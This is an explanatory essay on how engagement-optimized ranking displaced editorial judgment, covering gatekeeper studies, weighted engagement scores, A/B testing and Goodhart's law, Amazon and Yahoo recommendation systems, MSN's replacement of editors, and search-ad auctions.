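# How engagement-optimized ranking displaced editorial judgment in online platforms

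## Editors, written rules and learned ranking: the basic ideas

A website that sells books, reports news or carries its users' posts holds far more items than any visitor will look at. Ranking means putting those items in order, and because people pay most attention to the top of a page, the order largely determines what they see. In the late 1990s, people did much of this work by hand or wrote short rules for a computer to apply. By the 2020s, the largest shops, video sites, ad systems and social networks relied on statistical models trained to predict what each user would click, watch, buy or comment on. These recorded actions are usually called engagement, and engagement-optimized ranking orders items by how much engagement a model predicts each will produce.

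The change was only partly a matter of algorithms replacing editors, though people often describe it that way. Editors lost ground on shopping sites and web portals, but social networks had few editors to begin with. Before learned ranking arrived, most social feeds showed the newest posts first, adjusted by some hand-set rules. Google's search engine drew people away from human-compiled web directories, but the company kept a largely hand-made formula for web search far longer than its rivals did.

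### An editor's choice

Editorial judgment is selection by people who apply reasons they can state, such as importance, accuracy or taste. In 1950, the journalism researcher David Manning White published the best-known record of someone doing this, which he reprinted in *The "Gatekeeper"* (1964). For one week in February 1949, the wire editor of a Midwestern morning paper, whom White called Mr. Gates, kept every news-agency story that reached his desk. After each shift, he wrote on each rejected story why he had turned it down.

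Mr. Gates, the newspaper editor White studied, had room for about a tenth of the news agency copy he received, and he gave lack of space as the reason for rejecting a story in more than 500 of his notes. Other notes read "He's too Red" or "Never use this". He wrote nothing when he could not recall a reason. When White asked about his prejudices, he named Truman's economics, daylight saving time and warm beer, and added that he did little to help a "publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome". When three agencies sent him versions of a story about a Catholic cardinal's complaint over press coverage of a trial, he rejected all three and wrote a different note on each.

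Whitney and Becker (1982), in *'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers*, tested 46 editors from newspapers and television stations in two Ohio cities. Each editor picked 21 stories from each of two stacks of 98. One stack copied the usual news agency mix, heavy on politics and foreign news, and the other held equal numbers of stories from seven categories. Given the usual mix, the editors roughly reproduced it (a correlation of 0.71, though over only seven categories). When the mix was even, only 7 of the 98 stories were chosen by at least half of the editors, and the categories they favored bore no relation to those they had favored in the other stack. Seven is still more than chance would produce, so the editors did share some sense of what news is. But much of what looked like their judgment about the balance of the news came from the mix the agencies supplied.

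Small choices can also add up to a large slant. Editors at The New York Times could presumably have given a reason for each day's selection of obituaries, but the paper's own *Overlooked* (2018) found that the vast majority since 1851 were of men, most of them white. Even in the two years before the article, just over one in five subjects was a woman. The paper did not publish obituaries for Charlotte Brontë or Ida B. Wells when they died.

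Then there is capacity. Mr. Gates made one front page for 30,000 households. Nobody could have paid him to make 30,000 different ones.

### A written rule

A ranking rule is a formula that people write and a computer applies, such as newest first, most votes or highest bid. Anyone who knows the rule and its inputs can work out the order by hand. A search engine's rule may combine hundreds of inputs. An input is a hand-crafted signal if engineers set its formula and thresholds and can inspect them, even if they used data to fit it.

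Simple rules leave out much that matters to readers. Newest first, for example, gives a friend's wedding no more prominence than a stranger's lunch, and it favors whoever posts most often. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan points out that newest first is itself an algorithm, and not a neutral one, since accounts that already have a large reach tend to gain more. It also works badly when there are many posts. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it introduced ranking, users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. Which posts they saw must have depended a good deal on when they opened the app.

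### A model's prediction

The third way is to have a model predict what each user will do with each item. A paper on feed design, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes three stages that the big social platforms share. Software first narrows the available posts to a set of candidates. A ranking formula then scores each candidate. Finally, the software assembles the feed, mostly in order of score, with adjustments such as spacing out posts by the same author and inserting ads.

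The scores rest on predictions of how a user will engage with a post. According to Narayanan, these predictions are based roughly on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Similarity comes mainly from behavior. Two users are alike if they have engaged with the same posts, so the model can match them without data on whether they both bake bread. Individual predictions are poor. Users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. Over millions of users, the predictions are still good enough to find the posts that will spread.

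A platform usually predicts several actions at once and has to fold them into one number. The common method is to multiply each probability by a weight and add up the results:

$$\text{score} = w_{\text{click}} \times P(\text{click}) + w_{\text{comment}} \times P(\text{comment})$$

Take two posts, with invented probabilities that are generous by real standards.

| | Chance of a click | Chance of a comment | Score with both weights at 1 | Score with the comment weight at 5 |
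|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Post B | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

A ranks first with equal weights, but raising the comment weight to 5 puts B first. The posts, people's opinions of them and the model's predictions are the same in both cases. The order flips at a comment weight of 2, where both posts score 0.12.

The weight works as an exchange rate. At 5, the company is willing to give up five expected clicks for one expected comment. More data on clicks and comments will improve the probability estimates, but it can't show whether 5 is the right weight, because that depends on what a comment is worth. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that people reply to things because they are angry and watch things out of temptation. A deliberate "like" is better evidence than a click that someone valued an item.

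*Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) models the predicted level of each behavior as the sum of the item's true value to the user (what the user would think of it on reflection), the user's bias toward that behavior with that item, statistical noise, and the producer's effort to provoke the behavior. This explains why an action that means a lot when sincere might still deserve a low weight. It might be rare, which makes the predictions noisy, or producers might have learned to bait people into it. Engineers can measure some of this, but someone has to decide what "true value" means because measurement can't define it.

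Equal weights are as much a judgment as a weight of 5, because they treat a comment as worth exactly one click. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) makes the more general argument that a recommender needs some objective, and that a list of things to avoid doesn't provide one. For example, a rule against false stories in a news feed doesn't determine which true stories to show.

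### Tests, targets and proxies

A company that is unsure which of two sets of weights to use will often run an A/B test. It randomly assigns each user to the current version or the new one, keeps them in that group throughout the test, and compares a metric between the groups. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, the change caused it. The metric is often a key performance indicator (KPI), a number the company uses to judge a product or team.

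These tests gained authority by proving people wrong. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes an idea for displaying ad headlines on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that managors had given low priority for more than six months. When an engineer tested it in 2012, revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States, with no harm to the main measures of user experience. Most ideas do worse than expected. Only 10% to 20% of experiments at Google and Bing give positive results, which makes it harder to defend relying on expert intuition over testing.

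But a test only measures how a change affects the chosen metrics. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Bing experiment in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, and Bing's executives used both metrics to measure progress. The metrics rose because people who couldn't find what they wanted searched again, and the ads looked better next to bad results.

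Kohavi and colleagues traced the trouble by splitting the query count:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

The test's design fixes the number of users in each group. More queries per session can mean that people are struggling. More sessions per user suggest that people were satisfied enough to come back, so Bing made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging experiments.

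Sessions per user is still a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one cares about. Harry Shum, a Microsoft vice president, acknowledged in his introduction to Craswell and Radlinski's *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing* that no perfect measure of satisfaction exists, and that once the learning systems are powerful enough, the choice of proxy strongly affects the results people get. The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* gives Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

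Goodhart's law is too strong as a universal claim. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models a goal $G$, a metric $M$ and the discrepancy $\xi$ between them. Suppose a system keeps only the items that score above some threshold on $M$, and the threshold keeps rising. Sometimes $M$ stays informative and $G$ climbs to its maximum. In the weak form of the law, $G$ and $M$ stop being correlated, so raising the threshold further does not improve $G$. In the strong form, $G$ falls as $M$ rises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that the outcome depends on whether the goal or the discrepancy has the more extreme values. If a few articles are enormously valuable and the metric's errors are modest, the top scorers will be good. If the errors can be enormous, the top fills with items that scored high because of error, such as an article whose headline promises something it doesn't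 contain. Clicks might therefore work well as a rough filter but badly as the only thing a powerful system maximizes.

Tests can miss effects that take a long time to appear. Narayanan reports that Facebook found extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, and few tests run that long. Even a long test would miss some harms. If a feed damages public debate, the damage affects both test groups equally, so comparing them won't reveal it.

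### Imitating judgments and raising outcomes

A model can also learn from editors. For *NewsHomepages* (2025), Welsh, Kaz and colleagues collected some 363,000 snapshots of news homepages and trained models to predict, from the text of two neighboring stories, which one the editors had given more space. On *New York Times* pages, the best model scored about 93 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both wrong calls and missed ones. On a sample of 13 other outlets, models trained separately for each were right between 57% and 82% of the time. A fair amount of editorial judgment is therefore regular enough for a machine to copy, though how much varies by newsroom.

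This is imitation, because each training example contains a person's answer and the model improves by matching those answers more often. It will pick up the person's slant along with the skill. A model trained on Mr. Gates's choices would have learned to reject stories about the Townsend Plan, a pension proposal, because he never printed them. Outcome optimization instead trains a model to raise a particular result, without giving it right answers to copy. Any behavior that raises the result counts as an improvement, including behavior no editor would have thought of.

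Engineers moved away from expert judgments early on because of their cost. In *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, Radlinski and Joachims write that expert ratings of search results are clean but usually too expensive. Clicks are nearly free and practically unlimited, but they depend on a result's position. On the researchers' search engine for academic papers, users clicked the fifth result for about 5% of queries. They clicked the fiftieth result more often than that when the researchers moved it to first or second place. To correct for this bias, the researchers swapped neighboring results at random, so that each sometimes appeared above the other.

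Radlinski and Joachims wanted to use clicks as evidence of relevance, which is a different aim from increasing clicks, though the same log can be used for either. In the example of posts A and B, the model only makes predictions. The platform optimizes when it sorts posts by those predictions, and the company optimizes again when it keeps whichever weights win the A/B test.

Engagement still has some influence on a ranking system that imitates editors, because editors look at engagement figures too. Margarita Noriega, an early social media editor writing for Nieman Lab, recalls that publishers came to care more about what was "most read" than about what editors thought "most relevant".

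### Legibility

Legibility is how well a person can find out why an item ranked where it did and change the result on purpose. It helps to ask separately which inputs counted, what the ordering was supposed to achieve, and whether anyone can say why the item was chosen.

Newest-first ordering easily passes all three. Mr. Gates does worse than one might expect. He could usually give a reason, but his notes on the cardinal's story suggest that a reason written down afterward may not be the real one. The Ohio editors were following the agency's mix, an input they seem not to have examined.

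For posts A and B, the pattern is almost the reverse. Anyone inside the company can read the objective, because the weights are written down. Engineers can list the inputs, but it is much harder to say how much each one counted in a given case. It may be impossible to explain in words why the model gave B a 0.03 chance of a comment. Narayanan describes a technique from the 2000s that sorts films by hidden attributes inferred from viewers' ratings. Some of these may match what a person would call comedy or action, but the algorithm doesn't name them, and names wouldn't improve its predictions. An engineer who wants A back on top can lower the comment weight, but this will also reorder everyone else's feed.

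## Amazon and Yahoo: editors tested against automatic selection

Amazon and Yahoo both paid editors to decide what visitors saw first, and both automated much of that work in the 2000s. The evidence about Amazon comes mostly from the recollections of people who worked there. Yahoo's is better because its researchers tested the editors' choices against an algorithm's on live traffic for a month and published the result.

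### Amazon's editors and its customer data

When James Marcus joined Amazon as a writer in 1996, he was employee number 55 and the company sold only books. Its editorial department wrote the copy that advertised products and decided which ones to feature, according to *The Everything Store*, The Christian Science Monitor's summary of the journalist Brad Stone's book of the same name. Writers could include jokes in their copy. A 1999 advertisement for a lion backpack called it a "grrreat way to scare away" first-day-of-school jitters.

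Amazon collected data on its customers from the start. In *James Marcus*, a 2019 PBS Frontline interview, Marcus recalls learning early on that data collection was one of Amazon's businesses and that the site recorded everything customers did. He didn't see why anyone would care whether someone had looked at a Teletubbies book before buying Tolstoy. At most, he thought, the records might help steer people toward other books they would like, which seemed to him a service to the customer.

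Amazon did use the records that way, though its first attempt, BookMatcher, went badly. *Early Amazon* (2006), a series of blog posts by former Amazon engineer Greg Linden, describes its problems. BookMatcher needed at least 20 ratings from a customer before it could recommend anything. Its suggestions leaned heavily toward bestsellers and were often obvious or wrong, and the system was always close to failing under load. Linden, who was supposed to be working on other things, built a replacement that needed only a couple of ratings or purchases. Amazon launched it as Instant Recommendations, and it became the basis for much of the site's personalization.

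### Counting shared buyers

The method that made Amazon's recommendations famous is item-to-item collaborative filtering, which Linden described with Brent Smith and Jeremy York in a 2003 paper. Collaborative filtering means making recommendations from records of what many people did. Matching customers with similar purchases is one way to do it, but with millions of customers that search is slow, and someone who has bought two books doesn't clearly resemble anyone. Amazon compared products instead:

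1. Ahead of time, the software takes each product in the catalog and looks up everyone who bought it.
2. It looks up what else those people bought and counts how many buyers each pair of products has in common.
3. It converts each count into a similarity score and stores a list of every product's closest matches.
4. When a customer arrives, it fetches the lists for the things that customer has bought or rated, combines them, removes anything the customer already has, and shows the top of what is left.

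Only the last step has to happen while the customer waits, and it works for someone with a single purchase.

The conversion in step 3 matters because a raw count would favor bestsellers, which share buyers with almost everything. A common remedy is the cosine measure. Give each book a long list of numbers, with a 1 for every customer who bought it and a 0 for everyone else. The cosine of the angle between two such lists comes out as

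$$\text{similarity}(A,B) = \frac{\text{buyers of both}}{\sqrt{\text{buyers of } A \times \text{buyers of } B}}$$

Suppose 100 people bought book A, 25 bought book B, and 20 bought both. The similarity between A and B is 20/√(100 × 25) = 20/50 = 0.4. A bestseller with 10,000 buyers, 40 of whom also bought A, shares twice as many buyers with A as B does, but its similarity to A is 40/√(100 × 10,000) = 0.04, a tenth of B's.

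This formula is closer to a written rule than to the learned predictions behind a modern feed. Anyone with the sales records could check the 0.4 by hand. The formula doesn't show why those 20 people wanted both books (perhaps a professor assigned them), and it can't recommend a book that nobody has bought yet, though an editor with an advance copy could. It also doesn't optimize for sales. Amazon did that by testing whether showing the recommendations brought in more money.

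### The shopping-cart test

Linden's best-known story is about a test of this kind. Supermarkets put candy by the checkout, and he wanted an online version that chose items based on what was already in the cart. He built a prototype that added recommendations to Amazon's shopping-cart page and showed it to colleagues. Most liked it. A senior vice-president in marketing was firmly against it, arguing that it might distract people from paying, and persuaded others to oppose it too. Linden says he was then told to stop work on the feature.

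Linden prepared an online test anyway. The senior vice-president was angry to learn of it, but even top executives found it hard to block a test at Amazon. They would have had to argue that the feature might do more damage during the test than the company could tolerate. The feature won by so much that leaving it switched off was costing Amazon noticeable money, and the company launched it quickly. Linden later received one of Amazon's "Just do it" awards for the feature, an old Nike shoe presented in front of the whole company.

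Linden concluded that "measurement must rule", but his test supports that less than it appears to. The vice-president's objection was reasonable, since online shoppers abandon their carts far more often than shoppers in a store, and sales figures could test it. If the recommendations had distracted people from paying, the group that saw them would have bought less. Both men wanted more sales and disagreed about how to get them. If they had disagreed about whether to promote a fine novel that few customers would buy, the same test would have shown the effect on sales but not whether the novel deserved promotion.

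The test compared a cart page that had recommendations with one that didn't, and the result contradicted a marketing executive's forecast. This test didn't involve editors either.

### Amabot

Amazon came to rely more on data about past purchases to decide what to recommend. It fired most of its editorial staff or moved them to other departments, The Christian Science Monitor recounts. Many of the editors blamed Amabot, a program that generated recommendations from what each customer had already bought. In 2002, someone, presumably an Amazon employee, placed a classified ad in *The Stranger*, a Seattle newspaper, addressed to "Dearest Amabot". The writer called the program a "jury-rigged rust bucket" and promised that the "gorgeous messiness of flesh and blood" would win in the end.

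A fair comparison would measure how well products sold when editors picked them and when Amabot did, but the Monitor's account gives no figures for that, and Linden gives none for the cart test. Most of the history also comes from the side that won. Linden was describing his own success some years later, and he doesn't name the vice-president, who might remember it differently. Marcus did publish a memoir, *Amazonia*, but the protest people quote is from an anonymous ad.

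Amazon measured sales in the cart test, unlike sites that count clicks or minutes. Sales are a better proxy than clicks for what customers value, because someone who buys a bad book loses money and may return it, while someone who clicks a misleading headline loses only a few seconds. But sales don't capture all of an editor's work, since a review that warns readers off a dull book is useful to them but counts as a failure by this measure.

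### Yahoo's sixteen stories

Yahoo's front page was a portal, a starting page with links to mail, weather and news. Its most prominent panel, the Today module, had four slots for stories, and the first got far more clicks than the others. *Online Models for Content Optimization* (2008), by Agarwal, Chen and colleagues, describes the software that took over filling these slots.

Before the change, editors gathered and placed the stories, and everyone who visited at a given moment saw the same four. Afterward, editors still gathered stories, keeping 16 in a pool, adding a few new ones every few hours and removing stale ones. They were also responsible for the site's "voice", meaning the mix of material readers expected. The software chose which stories to show from the pool, but editors could overrule it, for example to put breaking news in the first slot immediately, and could limit what it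 showed.

The simplest version of the software tracked only each story's click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click. To keep the estimates current, the system rotated stories for a small random group of visitors, which gave each story 300 to 400 views in the first slot every five minutes. Everyone else saw whichever story currently had the highest estimated rate. The model also had to account for the time of day and for the drop in a story's click rate as the same people saw it again.

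The researchers then ran a month-long live test on four randomly chosen groups of visitors. Editors placed the stories by hand for one group, as before. The other three groups each got a different version of the software: the simple one, one that kept separate estimates by age and gender, and one that used a statistical model of visitors and stories. All three versions raised the click-through rate by about 30% to 60% over the editors' placement. Most of the gain came from people who would otherwise not have clicked at all.

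This is strong evidence that software can place stories to get more clicks than editors do, but much weaker evidence about editorial judgment in general. The editors changed their selection periodically, while the software updated its estimates every five minutes, so some of the gain probably came from speed. An editor watching the same live figures might have closed part of the gap, but the experiment didn't include this comparison. It also didn't measure importance or accuracy. The researchers acknowledged this and said they focused on clicks because the editors had already considered topic and voice when they built the pool of stories. They took the result as support for having editors set the limits and software place the stories.

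Because editors filled the pool, it also contained no rubbish that the software could use to raise clicks. If the same algorithm had chosen from the whole web, a 60% rise in clicks would have been far harder to interpret.

The personalized models, which used a visitor's age and gender, made better predictions on past data than the simple model, but to the researchers' surprise they did no better in the live test. Like the Ohio editors with their agency copy, Yahoo's software depended on the mix of stories it received, and Yahoo's editors had picked stories they expected everyone to like. When a story appealed especially to men, for example, there was usually another that men and everyone else liked more. Dividing visitors by age and gender could have raised clicks by only about 1%.

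In late 2009, Yahoo's chief executive, Carol Bartz, said that click-through rates in the module had more than doubled since the company began "pairing our content optimization technology with editorial expertise" (quoted in lecture slides by Agarwal, 2011). She credited the increase to the editors as well as the software. She was comparing two periods, with no control group of visitors who still saw the old page, so her figure is less reliable than the experiment's.

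### LinUCB: estimate plus uncertainty

The first system learned about new stories by showing them at random to a fixed share of visitors. This wastes views, because a plainly failing story gets as many as one that might be the best in the pool. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) proposed a better way to divide the views.

They treated the choice of story as a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown odds and learns about a machine only by playing it. Always playing the machine that has paid best so far risks missing a better one, but trying the others costs money. On the Today module, the stories are the machines and a click is a payout. The problem is contextual because the odds depend on the visitor.

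Their algorithm, LinUCB, shows the visitor the story $a$ with the highest value of

$$\hat{\theta}_a^\top x + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}$$

The list of numbers $x$ describes the visitor, and $\hat{\theta}_a$ is a list of weights the algorithm has learned for story $a$ from past clicks. Multiplying them together gives the estimated chance of a click. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix $A_a$ summarizes which kinds of visitors have already seen the story, and the bonus is smaller when more of them resembled the current visitor. Engineers choose $\alpha$, which scales the bonus.

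The bonus is easiest to see when the algorithm knows nothing about visitors, so that $x$ is 1. For a story that $n$ people have seen, the estimate is then clicks divided by $n+1$, and the bonus is $\alpha/\sqrt{n+1}$. In an invented example with $\alpha = 0.2$, an old story with 500 clicks from 9,999 views scores 0.050 + 0.002 = 0.052, and a new story with 4 clicks from 99 views scores 0.040 + 0.020 = 0.060. The algorithm shows the new story, even though its click rate so far is lower, because after only 99 views it could still be the better one. If people keep clicking it 4% of the time, its score will fall below 0.052 once it has had about 280 views, and the algorithm will show the old story again.

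In the real system, $x$ had six numbers. Five measured how closely the visitor matched each of five groups with similar tastes, and the sixth was a constant. The researchers derived the five from more than a thousand facts about each visitor, including gender, age band, location and what the person had read or used on Yahoo's sites. A clustering procedure formed the groups, and nobody had to decide what any of them stood for. The raw data on stories included topic labels that editors had attached by hand, so the software still drew on their judgment.

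### Testing on old traffic

Comparing many algorithms on live visitors is slow and expensive. Ordinary records of past traffic can't replace live tests because they show only how people responded to the stories someone chose to show them. Agarwal and colleagues had found that results on records from the editors' page were a poor match for results on live traffic. Li and colleagues avoided this problem with a method called replay, which requires records from visitors who saw randomly chosen stories.

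The researchers run the new algorithm on the recorded visits, one at a time. If it picks the story that the visitor actually saw, they count the visit, note whether there was a click, and let the algorithm learn from it. If it picks another story, they skip the visit. With $K$ stories in the pool, the two choices agree once in $K$ visits on average. The remaining visits are a fair sample because chance alone decided which story each person saw. Li and colleagues proved that the results match those of a live test on average, provided that the visits are independent and come from the same stable population.

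The method discards most of the data. With a pool of 16 stories, only about 2.25 million of 36 million visits would be usable. A companion paper, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), checked the method against live tests at Yahoo and found it reliable.

For the main comparison, Li and colleagues tuned each algorithm on about 4.7 million visits from May 1, 2009, then ran it on about 36 million from May 3 to 9. To protect business information, they reported click rates as multiples of the rate from random choice.

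| Method | Uses facts about the visitor | Click rate (random choice = 1) | Gain over ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | No | 1.596 | – |
| Story with the best overall rate, known in hindsight | No | 1.615 | 1.2% |
| Simpler uncertainty bonus, run separately in five visitor groups | Yes | 1.781 | 11.6% |
| LinUCB, separate weights for each story | Yes | 1.795 | 12.5% |
| LinUCB, some weights shared between stories | Yes | 1.730 | 8.4% |

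The 12.5% gain people usually quote is over ε-greedy, an algorithm that shows a random story to a small fraction of visitors (ε) and the story with the best click rate so far to everyone else. The comparison didn't include editors' placement. The 12.5% also can't be added to the earlier 30% to 60% to get a total gain over editors, because the tests used different periods and different pools.

The table suggests that most of the gain came from knowing roughly which of five groups a visitor belonged to. The simpler method that used those groups did nearly as well as LinUCB, and both beat a rule that used hindsight to pick the most popular story overall. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that personalization was useless. The groups in the later study reflected behavior as well as age and gender, which may have helped, but Agarwal and colleagues had also tried behavioral data in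 live tests and found no significant gain. The mix of stories in the pool may also have changed between the two studies.

LinUCB's advantage was clearest when data were scarce. With only 1% of the records to learn from, the version that shared weights between stories beat ε-greedy by 20.1%. Editors picked the pool of stories by hand, which kept it small. Li and colleagues tested with less data to see how the algorithms might perform if Yahoo enlarged the pool or let software assemble it, since there would then be too many stories for each to get enough views.

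Researchers also kept using the records for years. *Learning Contextual Bandits in a Non-stationary Environment* (2018) tested new algorithms on 45.8 million visits to the module from ten days in May 2009. Researchers who worked from such records took the pool as given and counted a choice as good if it got a click.

### MSN after the editors

By 2014 Microsoft's portal, MSN, had given up original reporting and was paying other publishers for the right to carry their stories. In 2018 it employed more than 800 editors to help select and present them, according to O'Sullivan and Gordon's 2023 CNN report, *How Microsoft is making a mess of the news*.

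In May 2020 Microsoft told about 50 contractors that it wouldn't need them after June. The Chronicle's *Microsoft is cutting dozens of MSN news production workers* describes them using algorithms to spot trending stories from dozens of publishers, then rewriting headlines and finding better pictures. One of them said the work had been "semi-automated for a few months". About 27 people at the news agency PA Media, who ran MSN's homepages in Britain, also lost their jobs. These editors had aims that a click-through rate doesn't measure. According to The Irish Times' *Microsoft sacks journalists to replace them with robots*, they followed guidelines that kept violent material off a page that many people, including children, saw whenever they opened a browser. They also aimed for a range of political opinion, avoided untrustworthy stories and gave space to smaller outlets.

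Microsoft said only that it evaluated its business regularly and that the pandemic hadn't caused the cuts. It later told CNN that in 2020 it began moving to a "personalized feed", with an algorithm tailoring the news to readers' interests. *Algorithms Choose the News*, an article from the time of the cuts, describes NPA, a news-matching system that learns people's preferences from their clicks and scores each story by how likely a given person is to click it.

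Within days, in early June, the software mistakenly used a photograph of Leigh-Anne Pinnock to illustrate an article about her Little Mix bandmate Jade Thirlwall's reflections on racism. Both women are mixed-race. Microsoft then told its remaining editors to remove stories about the mistake from its news services by hand. In July it also cut dozens of full-time MSN staff, many of them senior. A former employee quoted in Government Technology's *Microsoft Moves Away from Human Editors, Shifts to AI* said that the people still monitoring the homepage were there mainly to prevent more mistakes.

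In 2023 CNN listed worse failures at MSN. The site had featured false stories that President Biden fell asleep during a moment of silence for the victims of the Maui wildfire and that a San Francisco politician had resigned. It carried an obituary of a basketball player under the headline "Brandon Hunter useless at 42". It also placed a *Guardian* article about a young woman found dead in Sydney beside an automatically generated poll that asked readers to guess whether the cause was murder, accident or suicide. Microsoft switched off polls on news articles and promised to deal with low-quality stories, but wouldn't say how many editors were left.

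Former editors told CNN that false stories like these would never have had a prominent place on the page under the old arrangement. They are probably right about the worst cases, but they had lost their jobs to the new system, and CNN's report listed scandals without comparing how often false stories appeared before and after 2020. The poll was a different kind of failure because software wrote it, so the false stories are better evidence about selection. They came from outside publishers, some of them obscure, and predicting clicks does not filter out false stories.

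Publishers adapted to the algorithm. Gadget Review, a technology site, used slideshows and lists to appeal to it and branched out into cars, survival and kitchens because MSN's audience liked them. At the peak in August 2025, MSN brought the site up to two million page views a day, 98% of its traffic. *MSN removes publishers from platform without notice* (Brooker, 2026) reports that the site's MSN traffic fell from 26,000 views to 8,000 overnight in July 2026, and that its distributor passed on word that the algorithm was changing. In early August, MSN dropped the site altogether. Microsoft said that it reviews partners on "business, quality and operational considerations". The site's founder guessed that MSN now preferred big media brands.

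In November 2026 Microsoft relaunched the news feed in Windows 11 and its Edge browser with a rebuilt recommendation system, and said MSN.com would follow. TecStudio's *Microsoft renova feed do Discover no Windows 11 e Edge* (2026) reports that the feed draws on 1,500 publishers that passed an editorial screening and on more than 3,500 individual creators. Some editorial judgment has therefore come back, but it applies to publishers rather than to individual stories. Yahoo's editors could read all 16 stories in their pool, whereas Microsoft's partners add more than 45,000 videos a day.

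## Search advertising: from the highest bid to the predicted click

In 2002, years before software chose the stories on Yahoo's front page, Google began ordering search ads partly by how often people clicked them. The method this replaced relied mostly on a written rule that put the highest bid first, although the company that made the rule famous also had staff who checked the ads.

### GoTo.com's open auction

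Bill Gross, head of the company incubator Idealab, created the search engine GoTo.com in 1998. Other search sites ordered their results using human editors or a formula based on factors such as how often a word appeared on a page, according to Time's *Search Engines*. Spam was overwhelming those results. Gross thought charging for listings would keep it out, according to University of Delaware's *A Billion Dollars, One Nickel at a Time* (2006), a set of class notes on John Battelle's book *The Search*.

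GoTo let advertisers bid on search terms and listed them in order of their bids. InternetNews' *GoTo.com Claims More than 1,000 Advertisers* reports that they paid only when someone clicked, and that early prices ran from one cent to a dollar a click. Advertisers could also see each other's bids. After GoTo renamed itself Overture, Search Engine Watch explained that a link on the results page led to every advertiser's maximum bid. Anyone who wanted first place could look up the top bid and offer a cent more.

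According to Traffick's *Paid Search Results Are Here to Stay* (2002), GoTo's editorial reviewers rejected listings for search terms unrelated to the advertiser's site. Like Yahoo's editors with their pool of stories, they decided what could appear. But once a listing had passed review, its relevance did not affect its position. A toy shop that sold a few tricycles could outrank a bicycle shop by bidding a cent more for "bicycle".

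According to ClickZ's *Yahoo! to Try Overture Search Results*, Yahoo agreed to show Overture's top five listings on every search and said it would clearly distinguish them from the categories its editors had selected.

### Bid times click-through rate

Google had been charging advertisers each time an ad appeared. In February 2002, it announced AdWords Select (Google, 2002), which charged per click and ranked ads by both bid and click-through rate, so the highest bid no longer guaranteed the top position.

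Click-through rate matters here because a search engine that charges per click earns nothing from an ad people ignore. What an ad is worth each time it appears is

$$\text{value per showing} = \text{bid per click} \times \text{click-through rate}$$

Suppose one advertiser bids $2.00 and 1% of people click its ad, while another bids $1.00 and 3% click. The first ad is worth $0.02 per showing and the second $0.03, so the lower bid wins.

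The winner doesn't pay its full dollar, either. Google's announcement described a "Discounter" that automatically charged advertisers the lowest amount possible. Under a second-price rule, that means just enough to stay ahead of the next ad:

$$\text{price per click} = \frac{\$2.00 \times 0.01}{0.03} \approx \$0.67$$

At that price Google earns two cents per showing. If it ranked by bid alone and gave the same kind of discount, the $2.00 bidder would win and pay $1.00 a click, and Google would earn only one cent per showing. In this example, ranking by expected value doubles Google's income, shows users the ad they are more likely to click, and leaves only the $2.00 bidder worse off.

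It also makes irrelevant ads expensive. If only one person in a thousand clicks a casino's ad in bicycle searches, the casino must bid $30 to match the advertiser bidding $1.00. Traffick's *Pass Out the Cigars for Google’s New Baby* (2002) predicted that big companies would be unable to keep swamping relevant small advertisers with "ridiculously high bids". The arithmetic supports this, but Google's announcement included no figures on how much more relevant the ads became, and GoTo's reviewers were already rejecting the worst mismatches.

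A dishonest ad can still get a high click rate. Charging per click helps somewhat, because a shop that misleads people into clicking pays for visitors who don't buy. But a swindler who makes money from those visitors can afford to keep bidding, so Google still needed another way to keep fraudulent ads out.

Advertisers noticed at once that the new system was less transparent. ClickZ's *Google's Overtures at Overture's Advertisers* called it difficult to know where an ad would rank on Google, whereas on Overture whoever paid most came first. On the WebmasterWorld forum, raja4 (2002), in *AdWords Select bids double of Overture*, complained about not being able to see what competitors were paying and asked why Google didn't offer what Overture did. Search Engine Watch suggested a workaround it called "a real kludge", in which advertisers typed ever higher bids into Google's traffic estimator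 until it showed the position they wanted. This only gave an estimate for a new ad with no click history.

### Quality Score and the click predictor

Google had shown new ads too few times to get a reliable click-through rate, a problem Yahoo later had with new stories. *Google Slightly Changes AdWords Ranking Algorithm* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2005) reports from a forum thread that in April 2005 Google began using the rate for each version of an ad's text instead of an overall rate for the keyword. This left less data for calculating each rate.

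Google then made the click rate part of a Quality Score, which also reflected the ad's relevance and the page it led to. A poster from Wellesley College describes a simplified auction that ranks advertisers by their bid multiplied by their score. Each advertiser pays the bid-times-score total of the one ranked just below, divided by its own score, plus a cent.

| Maximum bid | Quality Score | Bid × score | Position | Price per click |
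|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 10 | 20 | 1 | $1.61 |
| $4.00 | 4 | 16 | 2 | $3.01 |
| $6.00 | 2 | 12 | 3 | $4.01 |

The ads appear in reverse order of their bids, and the advertiser in third place pays about two and a half times as much per click as the one in first.

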